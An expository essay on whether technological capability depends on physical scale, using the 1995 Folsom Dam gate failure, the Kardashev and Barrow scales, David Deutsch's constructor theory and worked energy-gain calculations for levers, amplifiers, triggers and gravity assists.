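# Technological capability and physical scale: how far tools let small agents control large resources

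## What capability, physical scale and control mean

Technological capability is the range and rate of physical changes that an agent (a person, an organisation or a whole civilization) can bring about on purpose. The agent's physical scale is the mass, energy use, extent and population of the agent and of everything its tools depend on. A person of 70 kilograms can direct a river, a power grid or a spacecraft, so capability does not simply increase with body size. How closely it follows the size of everything else, including the fuel, the machinery and the society behind the machinery, is a question for physics, engineering, economics and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Astronomers involved in that search needed a way to rank civilizations that nobody had observed, and their work produced the best-known measure.

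### One gate at Folsom Dam

Folsom Dam holds back the American River upstream of Sacramento, California. On 17 July 1995 its lake was full, and an operator began to raise Gate 3 to maintain the river's flow during a scheduled shutdown of the power plant. According to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials, in *Folsom Dam (California, 1995)*, water ran down the spillway as designed until the gate was open about 2.4 feet (0.7 metres). The operator then felt an unusual vibration and heard grinding, and within about five seconds the gate had swung completely open. Todd (1997), in *Folsom Spillway Gate Failure and Lessons Learned*, puts the discharge at 1,132 cubic metres per second, and nearly 40 per cent of the lake's water escaped before anyone could repair the gate.

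An operator's body supplies little of the power that the operator can control with tools. *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (Gray, 2021), an essay on measuring civilizations by their energy use, gives the power of a human metabolism as 100 watts at rest and 500 to 1,000 watts during hard work.

The signal was the command to raise the gate. It determined when and how far the gate would move but supplied none of the energy in the falling water. An operator could give the same command at a dam ten times as high.

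That energy came from the lake. Water flowing at 1,132 cubic metres per second releases about 11 megawatts for every metre it falls. PBS described a five-story cascade. If that means roughly 15 metres, the falling water released about 170 megawatts, roughly the power that 1.7 million people use at rest.

All of this depended on the support base, which is the people, equipment, materials and energy needed to make, run and replace a tool. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency in charge of the dam, lists eight spillway sections, each with a radial gate of 42 by 50 feet. People had to make the steel for those gates, inspect it and keep it working. Three days after the failure, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Inspectors Had Warned About Dam’s Gates* that the government had not acted on inspectors' warnings about the gates, though officials did not believe that neglected maintenance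 was the cause. Nine days after the failure, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the cause was still unknown and that only operator error had been ruled out. The part that broke was a diagonal brace in the gate. Repairs cost $20 million, and the dam safety association concluded in *20th Anniversary of the Folsom Dam Spillway Gate Failure* (2015) that ageing structures need maintenance and periodic reviews of their design. The newspaper reports don't establish how much poor upkeep contributed, but they do show that the operator lost control of the river without making any known mistake, because the gate could respond to commands only while the brace held.

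### Energy, power, control and influence

Energy is the capacity to do work, measured in joules, and power is the rate at which energy flows, measured in watts (joules per second). A lake stores energy, and the gate that releases its water sets the power. About 400,000 acre-feet of water (490 million cubic metres) left Folsom Lake. Falling 15 metres, that water released about 7 × 10^13 joules, which humanity now uses in four seconds.

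Capability can fall while power rises. When the brace broke, the power running down the spillway jumped, but the operator could do less than before because nobody could choose the flow. Control means bringing matter to a state chosen in advance, while influence means having any effect, chosen or not. The operator controlled the release until the opening reached 2.4 feet, and after that had merely caused it. Some control returned downstream, where the smaller Nimbus Dam moderated the flow and levees built for larger floods contained it.

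Control also always applies to a particular property. The operator at Folsom wanted a certain flow and did not care what path each drop took. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, proposes a much stricter unit, the control operation, which sets one two-valued property of matter to a specified value, whatever it was before. A device that leaves a switch on from either starting position meets this definition, but one that flips the switch does not, because the result depends on where the switch started. Gurses does not count heating, mixing, combustion or propulsion, because they change matter without setting it to specified values.

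This sense of control is narrower than the everyday one. Most people would say a thermostat controls a room's temperature, but it sets only that one number and not the motion of each air molecule. The two senses are compatible as long as one states which property is controlled and how finely. Reach, meaning how far away and over how much matter an agent can exercise control, is therefore a poor guide to control by itself. The Folsom operator had reach over hundreds of tonnes of water per second but specified a single quantity, while somebody placing one atom on a surface specifies its position very exactly with almost no reach.

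A small agent looks more capable than it is when an observer overlooks who chose the outcome. Gurses credits an operation to the civilization that specified its outcome. By the same reasoning, if the Bureau's operating rules set the target for the river's flow, the agent at Folsom was the Bureau, and the person at the gate was part of its means of carrying out the decision.

### Three claims about independence from scale

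A person who says that capability is "independent of physical scale" may have any of three claims in mind:

- *Independence from the body*: capability can exceed what the agent's own body could do.
- *Independence from resources*: capability can grow without more energy or material.
- *Independence from society*: capability can grow without a larger supporting society.

A person's capability can clearly exceed what the body can do unaided. With a lever, a person can shift a rock that bare arms cannot, even though all the energy still comes from the arms. Outside energy can make the margin far larger, as at Folsom. On average, however, the margin looks modest. Gray calculates that world power consumption in 2015 was 2,300 watts per person, which is 23 times the resting metabolism but only two to five times what a person can produce in hard work. He remarks that perhaps "we haven't gone all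 that far, yet". But people direct very unequal amounts of power, and a dam operator may direct many thousands of times the average for an hour.

We can test whether capability is independent of resources by holding energy and material fixed and checking whether the agent can do more with them. If engineers replace an old turbine with one that draws more electricity from the same water, their capability has grown without any more water. Such gains might continue for a long time or run out quickly, and we cannot tell which from one example.

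The new turbine does not by itself show whether its operators are more independent of society. If it needs an alloy that only a long chain of mines, refineries and foundries can supply, the support base grows while the amount of water stays the same. Conversely, remote controls might let one crew run two dams, directing twice the water with no additional operators. But the support base stays level only if the people who build and maintain the controls do not outnumber the operators replaced. That comparison is difficult in practice because the firm that makes the controls also supplies thousands of other customers, and any rule for dividing its workers among them is partly arbitrary.

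Evidence for one of these claims therefore does not support the others. A dam that one finger can open is strong evidence that people can do more than their bodies alone allow, but not that they can do so without rivers or steelworkers.

### The Kardashev index

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev was estimating, in 1964, how much power an extraterrestrial civilization could put into a radio transmitter. For that purpose he sorted civilizations into three types by their energy consumption. Ćirković (2016), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, quotes the definitions, whose figures convert to 4 × 10^12 watts for Type I (about what humanity used at the time), 4 × 10^26 watts for Type II (the output of the Sun) and 4 × 10^37 watts for Type III (the output of a galaxy). In 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan evened out the gaps to a factor of ten billion each and put Type 1.0 at 10^16 watts.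 The Kardashev index follows his spacing:

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10, with P in watts.

The logarithm counts powers of ten. Subtracting 6 sets the index to zero at one megawatt, and dividing by ten makes each whole step on the index a ten-billion-fold increase in power. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or 6 × 10^20 joules. Dividing by the 31.6 million seconds in a year gives an average of 1.9 × 10^13 watts. The logarithm of that is 13.28, so K is (13.28 − 6)/10, or 0.73.

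Small differences in K correspond to large differences in power. Doubling energy use raises K by only 0.03. Gray puts humanity's K at 0.58 in 1800 and 0.72 in 2015, which corresponds to about a 25-fold increase in power. Reaching K = 1 would take roughly 500 times the power humanity uses today.

A value of K means little without its formula, because published values also vary with the convention. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, finds indices for present-day humanity from 0.55 to 0.76, depending on the definition. A real gap that wide would mean a more than hundredfold difference in energy use. Some writers drop the fixed wattages. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), for example, uses a looser definition in which a Type 1 civilization has mastered all its planet's resources.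 By that definition, humanity is nearly Type 1.

The index does not account for how power is used. The same 2014 paper gives humanity K = 0.7 and all life on Earth K = 0.89, so the planet's plants, microbes and animals rank above human civilization. *Starry Messages* (2010) extends the scale downward, placing a town of 10,000 people at Type 0 and several thousand fleas at Type −I. The fleas are not a technological civilization, but the formula has no term that could exclude them.

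The Kardashev rating also leaves out waste. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) objects that a civilization that squanders its energy gets the same rating as one that uses equal power for sophisticated computation. Carbon Brief, in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, notes that fossil fuels made up 86 per cent of primary energy in 2025 and that roughly two-thirds of their energy is lost in combustion. More than half of the supply behind K = 0.73 therefore did no useful work. If people could do the same useful work without that loss, P would fall to about 8 × 10^12 watts and K to 0.69. No heat engine could avoid all of the loss, but a more efficient humanity with the same capability would still score lower.

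Ćirković defends the scale on other grounds, arguing that Kardashev meant it as a practical guide to what a search might detect, and that a civilization's power consumption directly affects how visible it is. That seems right, and it also shows why K cannot serve as a measure of capability here. K measures energy use, which is one part of physical scale in the terms above. If K were the measure of capability, capability could never rise without a rise in power, so independence from resources would be false by definition. K also omits the number of people involved and the mass of what they have built, for which Gray has proposed companion scales.

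### The Barrow scale

The cosmologist John Barrow turned the ranking inward. In his 1998 book *Impossibility* he classed civilizations by the smallest things they can manipulate, and Ćirković quotes the levels:

| Level | What the civilization can manipulate |
|---|---|
| I-minus | Objects of its members' own size: building, mining, joining and breaking solids |
| II-minus | Genes and the development of living things |
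| III-minus | Molecules and the bonds between them |
| IV-minus | Individual atoms |
| V-minus | Atomic nuclei |
| VI-minus | Elementary particles |
| Ω-minus | The structure of space and time |

Barrow argued for working at smaller scales because it had proved cheaper than manipulating the world at large scales, which takes enormous energy. Smaller scales also offer more room. Centauri Dreams, in *SETI* (2023), reports the philosopher Clément Vidal's observation that more orders of magnitude lie below human size than above it.

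The scale does not specify how many atoms a civilization must be able to place, or how fast, how reliably or at what expense, so a laboratory that moves one atom in an afternoon meets the wording of IV-minus as well as an industry that builds from atoms by the tonne. Barrow's word "manipulate" is also imprecise. He based humanity's claim to V-minus on fission power and nuclear explosions, but Gurses rejects that evidence because a reactor transmutes nuclei in bulk without setting the state of any individual nucleus. This disagreement is again about control and influence, and a civilization's level can depend on which of the two is required.

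Vidal combined the two scales by giving a civilization a position on each, and Gurses merges them into a count of control operations per second. Neither the Kardashev index nor the Barrow scale measures the support base. A civilization of a thousand people and one of ten billion could share the same K and the same Barrow level, even though the difference in population is what matters for independence from society.

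People can direct far more than their bodies could move. The open question is how far capability can rise without more energy, more material or a larger supporting population, and how much of each further gains require beyond that point.

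## The argument that knowledge lets small agents control large things

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford and a pioneer of quantum computing, holds that only the laws of physics limit what people can do. He made the case in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, worked on the physics behind it in a proposed theory called constructor theory, and gave a short version in a 2019 TED talk. The argument has four steps:

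1. In lifeless nature, large and energetic things affect small ones, and small things hardly affect large ones.
2. People can reverse this pattern with explanatory knowledge, which is knowledge of how and why things happen.
3. With the right knowledge, people can bring about any transformation that no law of nature forbids.
4. The reach of people therefore has no limit except the laws of nature.

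Deutsch concedes that knowledge is not enough by itself. In the book, he says that people can only keep creating knowledge in an environment that also supplies matter, energy and evidence, by which he means observations they can use to test their ideas. He writes that almost all environments would do if "suitably primed", in a passage copied in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a set of notes on the book.

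### The hierarchy rule

In the talk transcribed in Amara's *After billions of years of monotony, the universe is waking up*, Deutsch uses the term "hierarchy rule" for the pattern that massive, powerful things strongly affect lesser things and not vice versa. For example, a comet that hits the Sun vaporizes but barely affects the Sun. The small parts of a large object also have little effect on the whole, so astronomers can predict a star's behaviour billions of years ahead. Deutsch thinks the rule explains why no new kind of astronomical object has appeared for perhaps 12 or 13 billion years.

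He adds that the rule is not a law of nature and merely happens to have held everywhere except on Earth. This is still too strong, because the rule also fails in stars, as his own work shows. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) points out that carbon nuclei catalyse nuclear reactions there. A carbon nucleus captures four hydrogen nuclei one after another, gives off a helium nucleus and ends up as carbon again. This cycle supplies most of the power in stars somewhat heavier than the Sun, although carbon usually makes up less than one per cent of such a star. A loose stone that starts a landslide on Earth is another exception to the rule.

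I don't think these exceptions weaken Deutsch's argument much, because the carbon and the stone can each have only one kind of effect. Carbon speeds up the same reactions in every star that is hot enough, so heavy stars are as predictable as light ones. The argument requires a small thing that can steer large ones toward many different results, which is more unusual.

### Constructors and knowledge

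Deutsch defines a constructor as anything that can cause a change in other things without any net change in its ability to do so again. Catalysts, heat engines and car factories come close. The things a constructor changes are its substrates, and a task specifies which starting states of the substrates must become which final states. Until the brace broke, the gate at Folsom Dam was roughly a constructor with the lake as its substrate.

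No real machine is a perfect constructor, since all machines make errors and wear out. Deutsch therefore calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it and how well that thing could keep its ability to do so. By his definition, a machine that stops when its battery runs down is not a constructor for its task, because it cannot perform the task again. A correct description includes the charged battery among the substrates, just as the description of any task must include its energy source and unavoidable waste.

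Unlike the carbon in a star, some constructors can be programmed by replacing one part. Inside a living cell, for example, a structure called a ribosome assembles proteins, and it can make a different protein when given a different strand of RNA.

The RNA carries what Deutsch calls knowledge, which is information that tends to cause itself to remain embodied once it has a physical form in a suitable environment. Knowledge in this sense doesn't need a knower. Deutsch's example is the legendary ship of Theseus, whose decaying planks the Athenians kept replacing. Over the generations, the planks, the Athenians and whatever scroll held the plans all changed. Only the information lasted, including the ideas that made each generation want to keep repairing the ship, so Deutsch regards the information as the constructor.

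People create explanatory knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. According to *Book Review*, an online summary of the 2011 book, Deutsch considers an explanation good if it accounts for what people observe and is hard to vary while still accounting for it.

### Genes and the atmosphere

Genes controlled large amounts of matter long before people existed. Deutsch's example is the first genes for photosynthesis, which put oxygen into the air and transformed the planet's surface. He says in the talk that they reversed the hierarchy rule by a factor of 10^40.

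Deutsch does not explain the figure, but it is close to the ratio of the atmosphere's mass to a gene's. A gene of a thousand base pairs has a mass of about 10^-21 kilograms and the atmosphere about 5 × 10^18 kilograms, a ratio of 5 × 10^39. He also says that when human knowledge achieves the same factor, people will pretty much control the galaxy. This too is close to a ratio of masses, since the Milky Way, at roughly 2 × 10^42 kilograms, is about 3 × 10^40 times as massive as a 70-kilogram person.

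This comparison sets one gene against the whole atmosphere, but it took a worldwide population of microbes, powered by sunlight, hundreds of millions of years to change the atmosphere. If that population weighed a billion tonnes (a figure chosen only for illustration), the atmosphere was five million times as massive, which is a large ratio but far below 10^40. Deutsch could reply that the gene caused its own copies. It did, which shows that a small thing can start a very large process, but the agent was no longer physically small by the time the process had changed the air.

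The microbes also influenced the atmosphere without controlling it. Their genes controlled the assembly of new cells quite accurately, but oxygen was a waste product, and nothing in the genes set a target for its level in the air.

Deutsch responds to the precedent of genes by arguing that genetic knowledge has limited reach. He told an interviewer in Nautilus' *Are We Important to the Universe?* (2013) that life can acquire knowledge only of things that affected whether some gene spread. No gene contains knowledge of quasars, because quasars never affected a gene's success. He argues that explanatory knowledge, by contrast, is universal, so people can use it to understand whatever any entity can understand and to control any physical process, within the laws of physics. He expects that the Earth will soon be the only known object that deflects incoming asteroids instead of attracting them.

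The contrast between genes and explanations seems right. Evolution could not have prepared any organism to deflect an asteroid it had never encountered, whereas people can calculate the asteroid's orbit in advance and choose a different one for it. But the universality of explanation is a conjecture. The success of physics so far makes it more plausible without showing that nothing lies beyond human understanding. People can also understand a process without being able to control it. Astronomers can explain in detail how a star burns, but nobody can dim one. They may lack further knowledge or a large enough machine, and we cannot infer which from the universality of explanation.

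### From "not forbidden" to "achievable"

Deutsch's central claim is that people can achieve any conceivable transformation that the laws of nature don't forbid, given the right knowledge. He defends this by supposing that no law forbids some transformation, yet technology could never achieve it, whatever anybody knew. That permanent failure would be a testable regularity in nature. All regularities in nature have explanations, so a law of nature or a consequence of one would explain this failure. The laws would then forbid the transformation, which contradicts the supposition.

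*Constructor theory of time* (2025) repeats the division for constructor theory, where every task is either possible or impossible. The argument depends heavily on the premise that every regularity has an explanation of this kind, but some regularities may be accidents. For example, perhaps nobody will ever build a solid gold sphere a kilometre wide, even though no law prevents it. Deutsch allows for such cases and says that an accidental failure does not make a task impossible. He does rule out obstacles that must remain whatever people learn. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, a review for physicists, Barnum (2012) finds Deutsch's conclusions "often sweeping", but his detailed objections concern other matters, such as induction and quantum theory.

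*Book Review* concedes that the division can look like a tautology. If "the right knowledge" means whatever knowledge would do the job, the claim has little content. The review takes Deutsch to be making the stronger claim that no knowledge is off limits to people. But even that claim concerns only what people could eventually learn, not how long the learning would take or how much the work would cost.

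Deutsch's claim does allow for limits on time and resources. The book's version covers any transformation "to be performed in a given time with given resources". One of his examples is turning hydrogen into gold with a limited supply of energy. If people want a mass M of gold and have only a smaller mass m of hydrogen, relativity requires them to supply energy of at least (M − m)c², where c is the speed of light. Making a kilogram of gold from half a kilogram of hydrogen therefore takes at least 4.5 × 10^16 joules, about 40 minutes of humanity's present energy use, and an agent with less energy cannot do it, however much it knows. Deutsch presumes that any constructor would need much more than this minimum.

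This makes it difficult to draw conclusions about small agents. If the description of a task includes the available resources, the claim is hard to fault, but a shortage of resources can then make the task impossible, so an agent's reach depends on what it has as well as what it knows. If the description leaves the resources open, "achievable" means only that someone with enough knowledge and resources could do the task. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch sets aside a lack of knowledge or wealth as a merely "parochial" obstacle. That makes sense for a physicist studying what the laws of physics allow, but such obstacles are most of what makes a large task hard for a small agent.

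He also distinguishes an ordinary task from its "pharaonic" version, which includes obtaining everything needed to perform it. The term refers to the biblical pharaoh who made the Israelites find their own materials for bricks. The pharaonic version of opening the gate at Folsom includes finding the ore, making the steel and building the dam. Deutsch acknowledges that whether a pharaonic task is possible depends partly on local conditions, because naturally occurring resources differ from place to place.

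Constructor theory's proposed composition principle holds that any properly connected network of possible tasks is itself a possible task. So if people can mine, refine, forge and assemble, they can in principle do all of these in sequence. Deutsch warns that the principle may be only an approximation. Even if it is exact, it doesn't imply that a single agent could carry out the whole network, or finish it in a lifetime.

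A small result may also need a very large tool. Deutsch remarks that the simplest constructor able to produce one Higgs particle (far smaller than an atom) from hydrogen may well be an accelerator kilometres across. So constructor theory gives no general reason to expect equipment to shrink as knowledge grows.

*Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016) makes explicit that a task can be possible even if nobody ever builds a constructor for it. Deutsch sometimes goes further than his argument allows. In an email exchange that the journalist John Horgan published in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch called worries about resource depletion "fundamentally flawed". The distinction between forbidden and achievable tasks does not establish that. It leaves open whether people will find a substitute before a particular resource runs short, and a society can fail because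 it lacks knowledge that it would have acquired fifty years later.

### Exploratory engineering

Anders Sandberg, a researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also asks what the laws of physics permit, but he tries to answer with designs and quantities. He explains his method, exploratory engineering, in Hear This Idea's *Anders Sandberg on Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures* (2023). An exploratory engineer starts with well-understood physics and materials that could exist, whereas an ordinary engineer starts with the available materials and a budget. The exploratory engineer then works out a device in as much detail as the question needs, adding a safety factor wherever the figures are uncertain. The design may be absurdly expensive or look foolish to later engineers, since it only has to show that something of the kind could work.

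Sandberg's example is a solid-fuel moon rocket that members of the British Interplanetary Society designed in the late 1930s. After the war they revised the plan to take account of the German V-2, which burned liquid fuel. The Apollo programme later used a considerably different design, but the early studies had identified the problems and shown that they were solvable. The studies did not show that a small society could send anyone to the Moon, and a large national programme eventually sent people there.

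The method also shows where a proof is incomplete. Whole brain emulation would involve scanning a brain and running it as software. Sandberg says that researchers can already scan small volumes of brain and have enough computing power to emulate a fruit fly's, but don't yet know how to work out from the images what each neuron does. Deutsch's argument would class emulation as achievable if no law of physics forbids it, but it doesn't show which step is missing.

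Sandberg's list of what appears physically possible, in *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, includes these populations:

| Extent of settlement | Possible population |
|---|---|
| Solar system | At least 10^13 |
| Milky Way | At least 10^29 |
| Other galaxies as well | At least 10^38 |

He also lists Dyson spheres, which are swarms or shells of collectors that capture a star's entire output. One around the Sun would supply about 20 trillion times the power that humanity uses now, though building it might require dismantling a planet such as Mercury for material. In every example he lists, the agent is itself enormous. The list is therefore good evidence that physics allows much more growth, but it gives little support to the idea that capability can grow without an increase in physical scale.

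Sandberg excludes infinite matter, energy and computation, and thinks faster-than-light travel is unlikely. He also says people would have to set out for remote galaxies within about 100 billion years, before the accelerating expansion of the universe carries those galaxies out of reach. After that, the journey will be impossible because the galaxies will be too far away, even though the laws of physics will be the same. This is why the words "in a given time" matter so much in Deutsch's claim.

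### Which kind of independence follows

Deutsch's argument strongly supports the view that what people can direct does not depend on their bodily strength or mass. Programmable constructors explain how a small set of instructions can produce many different large results. The geologist Peter Haff takes an opposing view of large technological systems, arguing that the people inside them have much less control than they suppose. But his objection concerns who controls the machinery and does not rely on the weakness of the human body.

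The argument partly supports the claim of independence from resources. Better knowledge often lets people do more with the same energy and material, and Deutsch is right that only a law of nature could make such improvement impossible in every case. But the laws of nature also set minimum amounts of energy and material for particular tasks, as the gold example shows. The argument does not establish how close present technology is to those minimums, or how quickly people could approach them.

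Independence from society would require a universal constructor, a machine that could perform any physically possible task given only a program. Nobody has built one, but its owner would not need miners, steelworkers or a firm to make the controls. Deutsch wrote in 2012 that once such machines exist, wealth will consist almost entirely of knowledge. In his view, humanity does not already approximate one, because people might refuse to follow the program. *Book Review*, however, calls humans universal constructors.

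Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026) write in *Tests of constructor theory* that a universal constructor would have to find its own power and raw materials and maintain itself. In 2012 Deutsch had left open whether the smallest one might be the size of a molecule, but he and his co-authors now hold that a universal constructor is "necessarily a macroscopic device". They expect that someone can prove from the principles of constructor theory that such a device is possible, but nobody has done so. The experiments they review, such as those with single photons, concern other parts of the theory.

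Living cells make the idea of a universal constructor more plausible, since they already build copies of themselves from simple ingredients. *Constructor Theory of Life* (Marletto, 2014) argues that accurate self-reproduction is possible under laws of physics that contain no design for living things, as long as those laws allow matter to store digital information and there is enough time and energy. The paper also assumes an effectively unlimited supply of "generic resources", such as light, water and small molecules. That assumption is roughly true for a bacterium in an ocean. But someone using a universal constructor to build something the size of a planet would need a planet's worth of material, which the constructor's program could not supply.

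## How a small input directs a large flow of energy

Instructions cannot supply energy or material, but they can direct a large amount of energy, as at Folsom Dam. Engineers describe such cases by their gain, the energy or power directed divided by the energy or power of the signal. With a gain of 1,000, one joule of signal directs 1,000 joules. Some devices have gains in the trillions, but the lever, probably the most famous device for moving large things, has a gain of at most 1.

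### The lever

A lever is a rigid bar that turns on a fixed point. If the hand is ten times as far from that point as the load is, the bar pushes on the load with ten times the force of the hand. The hand also has to move ten times as far as the load. The energy that a force transfers equals the force multiplied by the distance, so the two effects cancel:

force of hand × distance hand moves = force on load × distance load moves.

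Because of friction, a real lever puts out slightly less energy than it takes in, so its gain is just under 1. Gears, screws, pulleys and hydraulic jacks also trade distance for force. In all of these devices, the user supplies the energy.

Pappus of Alexandria, writing some five centuries after Archimedes, credits him with the boast that he could move the Earth if he had somewhere to stand. To put a number on this, suppose that he has to raise a mass equal to the Earth's by one millimetre, against gravity as strong as it is at the Earth's surface. The energy is mass times gravity times height:

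(6 × 10^24 kg) × (9.8 m/s²) × (0.001 m) ≈ 6 × 10^22 joules.

Raising a load with the Earth's mass by a millimetre, against gravity as strong as at the Earth's surface, would take about a century of humanity's present energy supply. Archimedes, working at 100 watts without rest, would need about 2 × 10^13 years, more than a thousand times the age of the universe. A long enough lever would let him exert the necessary force, but if he weighed 70 kilograms and hung his full weight on the far end, that end would have to sink about 9,000 light years to raise the load by a millimetre.

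Nearly all of this energy is needed because of the gravity in the example. If the Earth floated freely, Archimedes would not need the lever. A steady push equal to his own weight would move the planet a millimetre in about 130 years and transfer less than one joule to it. The energy needed to move an object therefore depends on what resists the motion as well as on the object's mass.

The boast also shows that an action can use a great deal of energy while involving little control. Gurses does not count moving an object between two known places as a control operation, because somebody could undo the move. By that strict definition, Archimedes would use a century's worth of the world's energy and perform no control operations. In the everyday sense, he would have controlled the Earth's height, since he chose the final position in advance.

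### The amplifier

In an amplifier, a weak signal adjusts the flow of energy from a separate supply. In a household tap, for example, fingers turn the valve and pressure in the mains drives the water. In a relay, a small current through a coil creates a magnetic field that pulls a metal contact shut and completes a second, more powerful circuit. In one common kind of transistor, a voltage on one terminal draws electric charge into a thin channel, which lets current from the power supply flow through. In each case, the input provides only the energy to move the valve, the contact or the charge, and the energy in the larger flow comes from the supply.

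A small relay whose coil draws 0.4 watts might switch a 2,300-watt heater, a gain of nearly 6,000. The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California that compresses fuel for nuclear fusion, has a gain almost a trillion times higher. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Beam me up* and its companion fact sheet, *NIF Fun Facts*, describe how the laser builds up a pulse:

1. Capacitors, which store electric charge, fill up for about 60 seconds.
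2. They discharge through 7,680 flashlamps in 400 millionths of a second. The light from the lamps raises neodymium atoms in more than 3,000 glass slabs to a higher energy.
3. A device called the master oscillator produces a pulse of infrared light with an energy of one billionth of a joule.
4. Preamplifiers raise the energy of this pulse by a factor of 10 billion, to a few joules.
5. The pulse, now split into 192 beams, passes repeatedly through the large glass slabs. The passing light stimulates the neodymium atoms to release their stored energy as more light of the same wavelength, travelling in the same direction.
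6. About 4.2 million joules of infrared light come out, a gain of about 4 × 10^15.

The capacitors supply the energy in a discharge that peaks at more than a trillion watts. If the discharge stayed near a trillion watts for its full 400 millionths of a second, it would deliver about 400 million joules. On that estimate, roughly one per cent of the electricity ends up as infrared laser light. More energy is lost when optical equipment converts the beams to ultraviolet, and according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility*, more than 2 million joules can reach the target.

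The initial pulse contributes almost nothing to that energy, but it determines when the light arrives and how its power rises and falls. Experimenters can request a particular pulse shape, and the beams reach the target within 30 trillionths of a second of their intended time. A stronger initial pulse could not extract more energy than the lamps put into the glass.

The gain depends on what counts as the signal. The facility also has 850 computers, which manage more than 60,000 control points such as motorized mirrors and sensors. Assuming each computer draws 200 watts, together they use about 10 million joules during the minute of charging, more than twice the energy of the infrared light. If the signal includes that energy, the gain is below 1. Both figures are valid, but claims that a tiny signal directs a huge flow usually leave out the equipment that prepares the signal and delivers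 it to the right place.

An amplifier also works only while it has an energy supply. *Heron's regulator, Drebbel's thermostat, and Watt's governor* gives the example of a person trying to push down a motorized gun barrel. The motor pushes back at the slightest deviation, so the barrel seems immovable, but it falls as soon as the motor loses power.

### The trigger

A trigger releases stored energy. Once the release begins, the signal has no further effect, and the device cannot work again until it has a new store of energy. For example, a detonator in a quarry might fire on 0.004 joules and set off a tonne of high explosive, which releases about 4 × 10^9 joules, or about 10^12 times as much energy as the firing signal. The explosive gained that energy at the chemical plant that made it, and a stronger signal would not make the explosion larger.

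People can therefore control a blast only before they fire it. Quarry engineers choose where to drill, how much explosive to put in each hole and how long to wait between firing one hole and the next. These choices can determine fairly well where the rock breaks.

A sluice gate is an amplifier if someone can close it again and a trigger if nobody can. Gate 3 at Folsom Dam was an amplifier while the operator could adjust the flow, and it became a trigger when its brace broke. The lake then had to refill. At an illustrative net inflow of 100 cubic metres per second, replacing the 490 million cubic metres that escaped would take 57 days. The Sun supplies the energy for this by evaporating water that later falls as rain and snow in the mountains.

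Triggers produce high power by releasing energy much faster than it went in. The laser's capacitors charge for a minute at an average of about 7 million watts, then discharge at more than a trillion watts. The laser light itself peaks at 500 trillion watts, about 26 times humanity's average power use. But the pulse lasts only about 20 billionths of a second and delivers 4.2 million joules, the energy a resting person uses in 12 hours. If the laser could fire every minute, its average output would be 70,000 watts, comparable to the engine of a small car. In general, a trigger's average output cannot exceed the stored energy divided by the reload time.

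### Steering a natural flow

Sailors use energy that they never stored. Wind at 10 metres per second carries about 600 watts through each square metre facing it, so a 50-square-metre sail facing the wind receives about 30,000 watts, part of which drives the boat. The crew might exert a hundred watts on the ropes and rudder. Because the keel resists sideways motion, the crew can turn a side wind into forward motion and reach a place upwind by zigzagging. But they cannot make the wind blow, and its power is proportional to the cube of its speed, so the supply falls by seven-eighths when the speed halves.

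In a gravity assist, a spacecraft takes energy from a planet's motion around the Sun. Relative to the planet, the craft falls inward, swings round and leaves at the same speed at which it arrived, but in a new direction. If that direction is roughly the same as the planet's direction of travel, the craft ends up moving faster relative to the Sun than before. If a 1,000-kilogram craft arrives at Jupiter at 10 kilometres per second, relative to the Sun, and leaves at 20, it gains 1.5 × 10^11 joules, and Jupiter slows by roughly 5 × 10^-21 metres per second.

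Engineers steer the craft with small corrections made long before it reaches the planet. Changing its velocity by one metre per second a year ahead shifts its position at the planet by about 30,000 kilometres, ignoring the effect of the Sun's gravity on that shift. With a typical thruster, this takes less than half a kilogram of propellant and puts about 1.1 million joules into the exhaust, so the gain is about 140,000. An early push also makes a large difference to an asteroid's path, which is the principle behind DART, the spacecraft NASA crashed into an asteroid in 2022.

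Jupiter's motion around the Sun contains about 1.6 × 10^35 joules, far more than any spacecraft could use. But a flyby can change a craft's velocity by at most twice its speed relative to the planet, and the planet has to be in the right part of its orbit. Agents who use a natural flow are often limited by how much of it their equipment can catch, and when.

### Why high gain does not mean high power

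The worked examples cover a very wide range of gains:

| Example | Signal (joules) | Energy directed (joules) | Gain | Source of the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archimedes' lever | 6 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^22 | 1 | His arms |
| Jupiter flyby | 1.1 × 10^6 | 1.5 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^5 | Jupiter's orbital motion |
| Quarry blast | 4 × 10^-3 | 4 × 10^9 | 10^12 | Explosive |
| Fusion laser | 10^-9 | 4.2 × 10^6 | 4 × 10^15 | Capacitors |

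The energy directed happens to fall as the gain rises. Other examples would give a different order, but these are enough to show that gain is a poor guide to how much energy an agent directs. With G for the gain that a device has when its supply is ample, the rule is:

energy directed = the smaller of (G × energy of signal) and (energy the device can draw from its supply).

Engineers can raise the gain G by using one amplifier to drive the next, because the gains multiply. In the fusion laser, a gain of about 10^10 in the preamplifiers and about 4 × 10^5 in the later stages gives about 4 × 10^15 overall. Engineers could add more stages until random noise obscured the signal. But once the device draws all the energy its supply can provide, extra gain only reduces the input needed to control it.

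Directing more power does not necessarily mean exercising more control. Under Gurses's rule, a choice among W equally likely alternatives counts as log2 W control operations. Setting a gate to one of 64 positions therefore counts as six operations, regardless of its previous position and whether it holds back a pond or a reservoir.

### Carbon dioxide

People have also altered a very large flow of energy unintentionally. Burning fossil fuel warms the Earth directly, through the fire's heat, and indirectly, because the carbon dioxide it releases slows the escape of heat to space. Xiaochun Zhang and Ken Caldeira, climate scientists at the Carnegie Institution for Science, compared the two effects. They measured the effect of the carbon dioxide by its radiative forcing, the change it causes in the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it sends back to space.

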